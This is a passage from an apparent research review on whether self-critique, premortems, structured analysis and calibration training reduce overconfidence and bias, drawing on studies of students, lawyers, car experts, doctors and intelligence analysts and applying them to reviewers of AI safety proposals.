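The Marlins were a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last. Explaining how they might have won did not significantly reduce the bias, whereas explaining a win by any of the more plausible teams did. Among people who explained a win by a second team, those who thought that team less likely to win tended to give the Expos a higher chance of winning. An objection that a reviewer finds far-fetched may therefore have no effect, and Hirt and Markman suggest that it can reassure people that their original expectation was right.

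Considering a plausible alternative seems to work by making people think of further alternatives. People who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs did not rank that team any higher, but they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies about second on average, compared with third among people who had explained only an Expos win. Nobody had asked these groups to consider the Phillies, who went on to win the division. However, the Phillies were already leading the division during the study, so people only had to remember an obvious rival.

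The alternative can be another version of the same result. In another study, 548 students read about two fictional school football teams. Explaining a narrow win for one team and then a convincing win for the same team removed the bias, although the facts students remembered still favoured that team. This suggests that they were doing more than weighing the facts that came to mind.

It is less clear that their judgments were accurate. In the remaining study, 307 students read about two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, and estimated the correlation between a preference for risk and success in the job. Hirt and Markman had balanced the evidence so that it showed no relationship. Students who explained why risk-takers might do better gave an average correlation of 0.65, and those who explained why they might do worse gave −0.17. Students who explained two possibilities gave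 between 0.26 and 0.33, about the same as the 0.32 from students who explained nothing. The second explanation removed the effect of the first, but the estimates were still well above the zero correlation in the evidence. Students' confidence in their estimates did not differ between groups.

In all three studies, people who considered two plausible outcomes ended up close to people who had done no exercise, and never clearly improved on them. Considering alternatives can undo the harm from explaining only one outcome, which may be what the author of a proposal needs. But these studies give little reason to expect a benefit for a reviewer who is new to the proposal.

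### How many objections to ask for

A long list of objections can make bias worse, even if one plausible objection helps. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found this effect in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). They studied hindsight bias, the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was.

Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some did not learn who won. The rest read either that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had, and the researchers then asked most of this second group to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. The table gives the average probability students gave to the outcome they had read about. As a baseline, it uses the judgments of students who read no outcome and estimated one side's chance of winning.

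| What students read and listed | Experiment 1 (56 students) | Experiment 2 (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome, no list | 45% | 48% |
| An outcome, no list | not tested | 58% |
| An outcome, two thoughts requested | 55% | 54% |
| An outcome, ten thoughts requested | 76% | 68% |

(In Experiment 1, students who had read an outcome rated the chance that the other side could have won, so the table subtracts their answers from 100%. It does the same for the students who read no outcome, who gave the side they rated an average chance of 55%. The Experiment 2 figures are the ratings themselves.)

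The students asked for ten thoughts had more reasons to doubt the outcome than anyone else, yet they found it the most predictable. Sanna and colleagues attribute this to people treating difficulty as evidence. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth way for the Gurkhas to win concludes that there can't be many. On a seven-point difficulty scale, students typically rated listing ten thoughts a 6 and listing two a 3. Most of the students asked for ten thoughts listed fewer, with an average of 6.7 in one experiment and 8.8 in the other.

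Earlier work supports this explanation. In 1991, Schwarz and other psychologists asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, even though they had more examples in mind. When people could blame the difficulty on distracting background music, those asked for twelve rated themselves as more assertive.

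The evidence that asking for ten thoughts does harm is stronger than the evidence that asking for two helps. In Experiment 2, students who listed two thoughts gave the outcome a probability of 54%, not significantly different from the 58% given by those who listed none. The participants were also looking back at an event whose outcome they had supposedly learned. A reviewer deciding whether an argument holds or a project will work may react differently.

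Sanna and Schwarz reproduced the effect in *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), asking for 4 or 12 thoughts about a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election. When people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, the effect disappeared and there was a trend in the opposite direction. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, even contracting the brow muscles (as people do when they concentrate hard) while considering other outcomes made the known outcome seem more likely.

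Sanna and Schwarz worked on all these studies, so none is an independent replication. The effects are also surprisingly large. In both 2002 experiments, the difference between asking for ten thoughts and asking for two was more than one standard deviation, whereas the largest effect in the trivia experiments was 0.40 standard deviations. An independent team should repeat the work with more people before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

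For now, it seems sensible to ask for two or three objections rather than ten. The experiments compared 2 with 10 and 4 with 12, so they don't show how many is too many, and the answer probably depends on the person and the subject. A specialist may easily think of ten objections to a bad proposal. It may be better to set no target. In the more successful of their two experiments, Koriat and colleagues asked people for every reason they could think of.

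Asking for a fixed number of flaws can also make it harder to tell which arguments are weak. If flaws are easier to find in bad arguments than in good ones, the difficulty of finding them is a useful clue to an argument's quality. But almost every argument feels hard to fault when reviewers must find ten flaws and easy to fault when they need only one, so they learn less from the difficulty. Giving reviewers a fixed amount of time and letting the number of flaws vary might preserve the clue, though these experiments did not test that. Reviewers could also remind themselves that running out of objections may reflect the limits of their own knowledge, as it did for the people in the 2003 study who showed no backfire.

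### Premortems and confidence

A premortem also asks for reasons, but people start by assuming that the plan has failed. Much of the technique's scientific reputation rests on a misquotation. Klein's 2007 article cites one study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), and reports that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons" for it by 30%. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened actually gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study doesn't show whether the additional ones were real problems or padding.

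Explanation bias is another reason for caution. If explaining an Expos win makes one seem more likely, then explaining a plan's failure should make failure seem more likely, whether the plan is good or bad. We would therefore expect confidence to drop after a premortem even if it uncovered nothing.

Several experiments have found that structured self-critique lowers confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then suggested ways to improve the plan, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. That could be reasonable if their suggestions dealt with the problems they had found. But nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether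 the first drop or the later recovery was justified.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott showed 53 students an email from their university's IT department that announced a possible security breach and gave everyone five days to change their password. Before and after an exercise, the students rated how confident they were that this plan would succeed. Confidence fell more among students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, than among those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. The standardised effect was 0.81, which is large by the usual conventions, but the groups averaged fewer than 20 people. Here too, the researchers did not check confidence against an actual result.

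The largest tests are in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), which reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. In one study, people predicted the results of basketball play-offs. In the others, they made predictions about fantasy football, set a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and gave at least two reasons why, and others imagined doing well. The remaining groups either imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. Participants could also try to improve their prospects, for example by researching their prediction and changing it.

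Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure gave more reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and fewer about their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to act to improve their results.

Gandhi and colleagues call this pattern of blame a bias, but some of the blame may be accurate. Luck decides many basketball games, so a person who blames luck for a wrong prediction is often right. But planners can't fix a cause that nobody can control, which may be why people's behaviour did not change. A researcher who imagines that a safety project has failed could blame a shortage of computing power, or the release of a new AI model halfway through, and never question the design of the experiment. The exercise might be more useful if researchers had to name at least one cause they could have prevented.

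In three of the four studies, Gandhi and colleagues paid people according to how well they did, so in principle their confidence could be compared with their performance. The published summary describes a reduction in "(over)confidence", but its measures are of how well people expected to do. They do not show whether confidence fell more among the people who were going to fail.

These experiments gave everyone the same plan or asked people to judge their own prospects, so they could not measure how well people told good plans from bad ones. A direct test would give people some plans known to be sound and others known to be flawed, and check whether a premortem lowers confidence more for the flawed ones.

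### Premortems and better plans

Two other experiments measured how well people planned or performed, so their results are harder to attribute to general pessimism. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. According to Collins, the participants formed teams of four to six, and each team learned either to brainstorm or to conduct a premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to fit a torpedo, which had previously exploded only on contact, with a fuse that detects a nearby target.

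The researchers based the scenario on a real project, so they knew which unexpected problems had occurred. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique each team used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and checked them against those problems. Premortem teams identified more of the unexpected problems and more risks that scored highly on both measures. They also recommended better changes to the plan.

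This is the strongest evidence that a premortem helps people find real faults, and it comes from experienced professionals. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018), a dissertation on the comparison, reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests. However, the 101 participants formed at most 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same plan. The panel's criteria also rewarded teams for finding good risks, so the results show little about how many false alarms they raised. A safety reviewer who raised every conceivable objection would catch most of the real flaws, but the developer would still have to work out which objections mattered.

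In the other experiment, described in *Premortem light* (2016), 48 cadets at Michigan Technological University tackled six unfamiliar challenges in small teams on an outdoor course. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the cadets made better plans, were less likely to get stuck on one approach and made significantly fewer errors, while taking no longer overall. The results came soon after the planning, so the researchers could score them, which is rarely possible in a long research project. However, they scored the cadets' performance, not their ability to tell a good plan from a bad one.

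Part of the benefit may come from asking about failure in any concrete way. Later experiments at the same university compared the premortem with imagining a worst-case scenario. Among 72 people who evaluated a plan for an engineering task, the two exercises produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, though of different kinds. Among 82 people who evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. As in the 1989 study, the number of reasons does not show how many were right.

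The nuclear industry has used premortems on real projects. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American government energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems done over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It recommends the technique as a good way to identify risks. This is useful evidence that teams will do premortems and find them worthwhile. But this was not a controlled experiment, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the premortems from that of the people and projects.

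In a team, a premortem may work mainly by bringing out what somebody already knows. Klein describes one held for a military project to build software for planning air campaigns, in which a team member who had kept quiet until then said that the algorithms would not run well on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in a group, but they had only 43 students, who all read the same short email and so had little private knowledge to share. A research team is more like Klein's example, since the person who ran the experiments may know about a weakness that never reached the written proposal. An outside reviewer doing a premortem alone would not have that knowledge.

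## Trials with lawyers, doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the trivia and argument experiments were students or members of the public. Professionals know more about their subject, so they should be able to think of better objections. But they may have thought of those objections already, and their income or reputation may depend on the answer. In the largest trial with professionals, researchers asked lawyers about their own cases.

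### Lawyers predicting their own cases

For *Insightful or Wishful*, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and three other psychologists recruited American litigators who had a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer described the least they would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving that or better. Before the estimate, the researchers asked some of the lawyers, chosen at random, to give reasons why they might fall short. After each case ended, the researchers telephoned for the outcome and compared it with the original goal.

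The final sample was 481 lawyers from 44 states. Average confidence was 64.3% both for the 212 who gave reasons first and for the 269 who did not. Overall, the lawyers met their goals in 56.8% of cases, so they were overconfident by 7.5 points. For lawyers who were more than 60% confident, the published test statistics imply greater overconfidence, of about 16 points, whether or not they had given reasons.

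The trial's margin of error on the difference in average confidence is about 3.7 points in either direction. That rules out a drop as large as the 4 to 5 points that listing unknowns produced with trivia questions, but not the 2.3 points in the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues. People in that experiment may have improved by choosing better answers, but the lawyers could not, because they were estimating the chance of reaching a goal they had already set.

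Only lawyers who gave themselves less than a 45% chance showed any sign of a benefit. Among them, the 38 who had not given reasons did much better than they expected, while the 27 who had were well calibrated. This may well be a chance result, because the groups were small and the researchers had expected the exercise to help lawyers who were too confident.

Experience did not reduce overconfidence either. Lawyers with more than 10 years of practice had an average confidence of 63% and met their goals 55% of the time. For those with less experience, the figures were 65% and 57%.

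Part of the reason may be that lawyers misremember what they were aiming for. After the case, the researchers asked them whether they had achieved their minimum goal, without reminding them what it was, and 66% said yes. Judging by those answers, they had not been overconfident, so they had no error to learn from. Of the 208 lawyers who had fallen short of their original goal, two-thirds were pleased with the outcome. Researchers who never write down what would count as success for a project could misremember their goals in the same way.

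### How far to trust the result

Of the 859 lawyers who completed the first survey, only 56% completed the second, mostly because their trials had been postponed until after the study ended. Postponed cases may be harder to predict than those that finish on time. The group sizes, 212 and 269, are also a little suspicious. If each lawyer had an equal chance of being in either group, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Either the researchers did not aim for equal groups, or more lawyers dropped out of one group than the other, which would make the comparison less reliable.

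Some lawyers in the reasons group may not have done the exercise properly. Eighteen refused to give any reason why they might fail. The researchers rightly kept them in the group, because removing them would have undone the random assignment, but keeping them slightly dilutes any effect. A bigger concern is that 59% of the sample filled in a paper questionnaire at a training seminar, where nobody could control the order in which they answered, so some may have written their probability before their reasons. These problems could hide a small benefit but are less likely to hide a large one.

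### Why giving reasons did not help

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suspect that the lawyers cared too much about their cases. In earlier experiments, people who argued a simulated case became less biased towards their own side after considering its weaknesses. But the experimenters had assigned them the case, whereas a practising lawyer has a client and a professional duty to argue the client's side. Lawyers may also need to feel confident to do their job well.

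Another possibility is that the lawyers learned nothing new from the exercise. Litigators spend months preparing for the other side's arguments, so a lawyer who says 70% has probably already allowed for problems such as a hostile witness or an unsympathetic client. Writing these down would then not change the estimate. This explanation fits the identical averages well, but it does not explain why the lawyers were overconfident to begin with. Perhaps they knew the weaknesses but gave them too little weight.

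The reasons themselves were mostly about other people or circumstances. The researchers classified the first reason that each lawyer gave:

| Type of reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 37.5% |
| Judge or jury | 24.8% |
| Witnesses | 14.2% |
| Client | 12.5% |
| Court, location or precedent | 8.0% |
| Skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side | 3.2% |

People in the premortem experiments by Gandhi and colleagues also tended to blame things outside their control. That tendency does not explain why the lawyers' confidence did not fall, because an unpredictable jury is a good reason to be less sure of winning.

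The order of the questions may also have mattered. Every lawyer described a win before thinking about failure, which may have made winning seem more likely, as explaining a win did for the baseball fans. The researchers suggest that the lawyers started from the result they wanted and adjusted too little for what could go wrong. They cite a similar result from Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000), in which imagining pessimistic scenarios did not make people less optimistic about when they would finish their own tasks. A researcher judging a proposal they have just written is in much the same position.

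### Car experts and a suggested price

Self-critique had a much clearer effect on experts judging somebody else's property. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) studied anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just considered. Neither warning people about anchoring nor offering a prize for accuracy reduces it.

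An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 German car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience, and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000 marks, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Half of the experts gave their own estimates straight away. The experimenter told the other half that a friend had disagreed with the price, and asked them for arguments against it before they gave their estimates.

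| Price suggested | Estimate with no arguments | Estimate after arguing against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

Arguing against the suggested price reduced its influence by two-thirds, but each group had only 15 experts, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Experts who heard that a friend thought 5,000 marks was too high had also been given a second opinion as well as a prompt to think, and the second opinion alone could have changed their estimates. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that experts who gave more arguments against the high price tended to give lower estimates, which suggests that the arguments mattered. But that correlation was only marginally significant, and they found none for the low price.

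It is also unclear whether the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 marks if bought from one. Among the experts who heard the high price, the average estimate was within this range when they gave no arguments, and below the range when they argued against the price.

A follow-up with 31 students helps explain this. They estimated the chances of two political events after seeing a figure of 20% or 80% that they believed was random, and some listed three arguments for or against each event happening. Arguments for raised the estimates and arguments against lowered them, whichever figure the students had seen. Considering the opposite therefore seems to push a judgment in one direction, which helps only if the judgment was wrong in the other. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that correcting for an influence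 that does not exist may make an accurate judgment worse.

The other well-known success is a 1988 study by Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart of hindsight bias among neuropsychologists who had learned the correct diagnosis of a case. Giving a reason why each rival diagnosis might have been right reduced this bias.

Both studies show that experts can respond to considering the opposite, and researchers often cite them as evidence that it works on experts. But neither study measured overconfidence. In both, the experimenters introduced the distortion themselves, by suggesting a price or revealing a diagnosis, so they could aim the exercise directly at that distortion.

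### Doctors reflecting on a diagnosis

Medical researchers have measured whether self-critique leads to more correct verdicts, which is closer to what a safety reviewer needs to know. The most successful procedure is deliberate reflection. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, doctors read a case and make an initial diagnosis. They then list the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those they would expect to see but do not. Next they think of alternative diagnoses and do the same for each.

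The third list is unusual because the doctor also has to look for missing evidence, whereas in most forms of self-critique people look for problems with the evidence in front of them. It resembles listing unknowns, except that the doctor has to work out what findings to expect if the diagnosis is right and check the case notes for them. A reviewer of a safety argument could similarly ask what test results they would expect if the argument were sound, and whether the developer had reported them.

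In 2010, Silvia Mamede and colleagues tested whether reflection improves diagnosis by doctors training in internal medicine. Some doctors misdiagnosed cases that looked like a different disease they had recently come across, and their diagnoses improved when they reflected on the cases. Two later reviews of ways to improve diagnosis, by Lambe and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues, ranked deliberate reflection among the most effective and consistently successful methods.

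General warnings about bias have worked less well. In a trial reported in 2014, Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students cognitive forcing strategies, which are rules for checking for a particular mistake, such as ending the search after finding one problem. These students went on to make the same kinds of error as students without the training. A rule like this works only if people recognise the situation it was written for, whereas doctors using deliberate reflection apply the same steps to every case.

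Reflection does not always help. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018), students who reflected on their first diagnosis corrected wrong diagnoses at about the same rate as they abandoned right ones. Their confidence hardly changed, whether they did a short version of the exercise or a longer one that asked for more alternatives. One explanation is that the students had already reasoned carefully before writing down a first diagnosis. Another is that they could not tell when they were wrong, so further thought was as likely to lead them away from the right answer as towards it.

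These trials provide more evidence about accuracy than about confidence. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) note that earlier research had found that reflection improved diagnoses in internal medicine and general practice, but had not examined whether it affects calibration. Doctors whose diagnoses improve with reflection could still be overconfident, particularly if the extra effort makes them surer of their final answer.

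*Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2017), a wider review, covers 87 studies of attempts to reduce bias in judgments about health and rates 60 of the interventions as at least partly successful. This probably overstates the field's success. Only 13 of the studies involved health professionals, and studies of technological aids, such as visual displays, were about as common as studies of ways of thinking. The 60 also include partial successes, and journals may be less likely to publish failures.

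### Scoring rival explanations

Intelligence agencies use structured self-critique more routinely than most organisations do. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, a 2004 law required American agencies to use structured techniques. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed to stop analysts from favouring evidence that fits their preferred explanation.

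The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). After removing evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings in each column. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the most likely.

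This scoring rule discards useful information. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. A rival explanation with no support and one mild inconsistency scores −1 and ranks higher. The rule also ignores base rates, or how common each possibility is before anyone looks at the evidence.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), 50 British intelligence analysts tried to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. Half had just completed a half-day of training in ACH and had to use it, while the rest could approach the problem as they liked. The analysts had an average of only 14 months' experience.

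Everyone learned how large each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics were within it, such as speaking a particular language. They also learned which of these the man had. The researchers could calculate the right answer from this information, assuming the characteristics were independent of each other. The man had a 46% chance of being a Conda, 31% of being a Dengo, 15% of being a Bango and 8% of being an Acanda.

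ACH made almost no difference to whether analysts picked the most likely tribe, the Conda. Nine of the 25 who used ACH picked it (36%), compared with 8 of the 24 others who reached a conclusion (33%). Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

The technique did change how they reasoned. Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which characteristics were informative. Their ratings of usefulness had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But only 3 of them took account of the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the others. The man's characteristics fitted the Acanda about as well as the Conda, so he was more likely to be Conda mainly because there were six times as many of them.

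Most of the trained analysts also ignored the scoring rule. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as ACH requires, while 19 counted the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues think this was an improvement because it used more of the information. The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day of training, not as Heuer designed it. That is arguably the more relevant test for an agency deciding whether to provide the training.

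Other trials have been no more encouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), which had only 24 participants, found that ACH reduced bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with some, partly because the experienced group was less biased to start with. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin compared ACH with a method based on Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, and found that neither improved accuracy. Across the six experiments published by the time of a recent review, ACH had little or no overall benefit.

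### Adjusting the answers afterwards

The tribe experiment also tested an alternative that requires no extra work from the analysts. After finishing the task, they gave a separate probability for each of the four tribes. The four should have added up to 100%, since the man had to belong to exactly one. The totals averaged 177% among analysts who had used ACH and 154% among the others. On average, an analyst's probability for a tribe was 26 percentage points away from the correct figure with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

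The researchers then adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100%. If an analyst gives the tribes 30%, 40%, 60% and 50%, the total is 180%, and taking 20 points off each brings it down to 100%. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, so the two steps together removed 61% of the error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

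Even after the correction, the typical analyst did worse than somebody who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25%, which would have produced an average error of 13.5 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from pulling extreme numbers towards the middle, as the reviewer in the first section did by giving every argument 60%. The average of all 50 analysts, however, did beat giving each tribe 25%. Averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes from most to least likely, which did not happen when the researchers averaged random numbers, so the analysts evidently had some knowledge that was hard to see in any one person's answers.

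A safety team could easily copy the averaging by having three reviewers give probabilities separately before they discuss an argument. The correction is harder to apply because it needs a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. A reviewer could divide 100% between "the argument holds" and several specific ways it could fail, but would have to define these so that they don't overlap.

Lowering everyone's confidence would also be wrong for some experts. A study of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts found that analysts were underconfident overall. The Behavioural Insights Team describes an experiment in which calibration training helped overconfident analysts with estimation tasks but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks. It would therefore make sense to check whether a group of reviewers tends to be overconfident or underconfident before choosing a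 method.

### What separates the successes from the failures

No trial has compared these professions directly, and the studies measured different things, so any explanation of the pattern is an inference.

Self-critique seems to help when people have overlooked something that the exercise can reveal. Car experts who had just heard a high price were probably thinking about what made the car valuable, and the question reminded them of its faults. Doctors who go back through a case may notice a symptom that does not fit. Nearly all the intelligence analysts already knew the possibilities, since 48 of the 50 easily identified all four tribes. They struggled to combine the evidence, and a matrix that left out base rates did not help them do that. The lawyers had probably also thought of most of the ways they could lose.

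Having a stake in the answer probably also matters, but the evidence for this is weaker. The lawyers had a strong stake in their cases, while the car experts had little at stake in the price of a stranger's Opel. But the medical students and intelligence analysts had no stake, and they did not benefit.

If this account is right, an outside reviewer who can check a safety argument against the underlying test results is more likely to benefit from self-critique than the argument's author. Reviewers who have seen a developer's risk estimate resemble the car experts, and could benefit from listing arguments against that estimate before making their own. The author of a proposal is more like the litigator. A trial could ask lawyers to do the exercise on their own cases and on a colleague's, using the same file, to separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of already knowing the objections.

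## Whether the effects last and carry over to new tasks

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers prompted people for contrary reasons, unknowns or a premortem, and collected their judgments soon afterwards. Hardly any researchers asked for more judgments weeks later without the prompt, so these experiments can't show whether the effect lasts. The second experiment by Koriat and colleagues, for example, included no later test.

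Some uses don't require the effect to last after the prompting stops. If a review form asks for the strongest objection to every proposal, reviewers don't have to remember to look for one. They do have to keep doing it properly, and by the fiftieth proposal they may be copying out the same objection. In the 1980 experiment, miscalibration stayed between 0.010 and 0.012 across three successive sets of ten prompted questions. This is a little reassuring, but it shows only that the effect neither grew nor wore off within a single session.

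Training is different because people have to apply it later, without a reminder. Its effects have to last, which psychologists call retention, and carry over to new tasks, which they call transfer. A safety researcher would need both, because a course would have to use questions with known answers, and the researcher would later be judging safety proposals.

### Calibration training

The most direct training for overconfidence is to have people state probabilities, show them how often they were right, and repeat. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) did this in the 11-session study mentioned earlier. People made almost all their progress after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others.

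Koriat and colleagues suggest that people who improve this quickly have mostly learned to adjust the numbers they report. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of someone who notices that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure, and starts saying 65% instead. The essay also describes a short webinar by Hubbard Decision Research, a company that sells calibration training. Two newcomers began it grossly overconfident and were perfectly calibrated on the last set of questions.

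An adjustment like this doesn't change discrimination, because the person still ranks their answers in the same order. It also works only on questions like the ones in the training. If the same person is right 80% of the time when they feel 80% sure about another subject, saying 65% makes them underconfident by 15 points. The failures of transfer suggest that subjects differ in this way.

The earlier warning that training can make underconfident analysts worse comes from *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024), which tested a longer course from the same company on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours, includes six practice tests with feedback, and teaches people to do a premortem on their own estimates. Trainees also imagine choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if their answer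 is right, and the other pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Anyone who prefers the second bet is claiming more confidence than they have.

Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations. For each of 20 other cities, they также gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the population. Before the course, they were overconfident in their ranges, which were too narrow, but underconfident on the true-or-false questions. After the course, overconfidence in the ranges had fallen by 1.17 standard deviations, while underconfidence on the true-or-false questions had grown by 0.37 standard deviations.

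Improvement on one task did not correlate with improvement on the other, even though both were about city populations. It should have if the analysts had become better at sensing how much they knew. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. The course's content supports this conclusion, since it focused much more on overconfidence than on underconfidence and taught trainees to start with extremely wide ranges. The study had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the change. Most analysts also took the second test within five days of finishing the course, which is too soon to show whether the change lasted.

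A broader analysis by Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, combined 46 articles on training that might help people monitor their own thinking. It also found a smaller average improvement in discrimination (0.33 standard deviations) than in over- or underconfidence (0.49). Longer training was not significantly more effective than shorter training, which fits the quick learning that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff saw. But the articles range from meditation to children's mathematics lessons, so the averages are only a rough guide to what a course for researchers would achieve.

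### Debiasing games and videos

Researchers have tested retention more thoroughly for other biases. IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, paid for computer games and videos to reduce six biases that affect analysts. The six included confirmation bias but not overconfidence, and the training taught people to consider alternative explanations and evidence against their view.

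Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, ran two experiments, each covering three biases. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a game for about an hour. In one game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions from limited evidence. After each level, experts explain the biases, and players see how biased their own decisions were and do practice problems. Participants took a bias test before the training, immediately afterwards and 8 or 12 weeks later.

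| Training | Reduction in bias immediately | Reduction in bias at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| Experiment 1: video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Experiment 2: game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Experiment 2: video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

About three-quarters of the games' effect remained two or three months later, among the roughly 80% of participants who took the final test. The effect on confirmation bias faded faster. The game reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations at first and by 0.58 after eight weeks, while the video reduced it by 0.38 and then 0.26.

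Learning to recognise a bias was not enough to avoid it. In the first experiment, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on identifying biases immediately afterwards, compared with 59 for people who played the game, but the video group committed more biases. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the game reduced bias more because it gave players personal feedback and practice.

The test covered six kinds of confirmation bias, but the game taught only three. Immediately after playing, players had improved by almost 0.8 standard deviations on both the taught and untaught kinds. Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the taught kinds and 0.65 on the untaught ones. Morewedge and colleagues treat this as evidence that the training generalises. But it is strange that players retained more improvement on the untaught kinds. They may have got better at the test by taking it repeatedly,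 and neither experiment had an untrained group to check this.

*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes another study that did include a control group. People in that group watched a video unrelated to bias and were less biased eight weeks later than immediately after watching it. They improved less than people who played the games, so practice at the test probably explains some but not all of the lasting effect.

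Korteling and colleagues looked for every experiment that had tested whether debiasing lasts at least two weeks or changes behaviour outside the training. Of the 52 articles they screened, 12 qualified, and 11 of those tested games or videos on the same few biases. Most showed some benefit after 4 to 12 weeks. But in one experiment three games were no better than a video after 12 weeks, and in another neither a game nor a video reduced people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others.

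Only one of the 12 articles that Korteling and colleagues reviewed covered overconfidence. In that study, 154 people learned either the definitions of several biases and ways to counter them, or how to spot the same bias in different situations. Four weeks later, neither kind of training had significantly improved performance on any individual bias, including overconfidence. Learning to spot the same bias in different situations did improve a combined score for four statistical errors, such as neglecting base rates. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to say that debiasing training substantially improves real decisions. They would like follow-ups of at least a year and suspect that some unsuccessful studies were never published.

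### An unannounced test

The same review found only one study of whether training changes what people do when they don't know they are being tested for bias. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge offered one of the games to graduate business students in Paris. The students also had to solve a business case in an ordinary class, without being told that the two were connected. Some had played the game before seeing the case, and others had not.

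In the case, the head of a racing team must decide whether to enter a race when the engine might fail. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launching in cold weather. The possible winnings make racing attractive. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, and it looks inconclusive. A second shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Comparing the two shows that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold.

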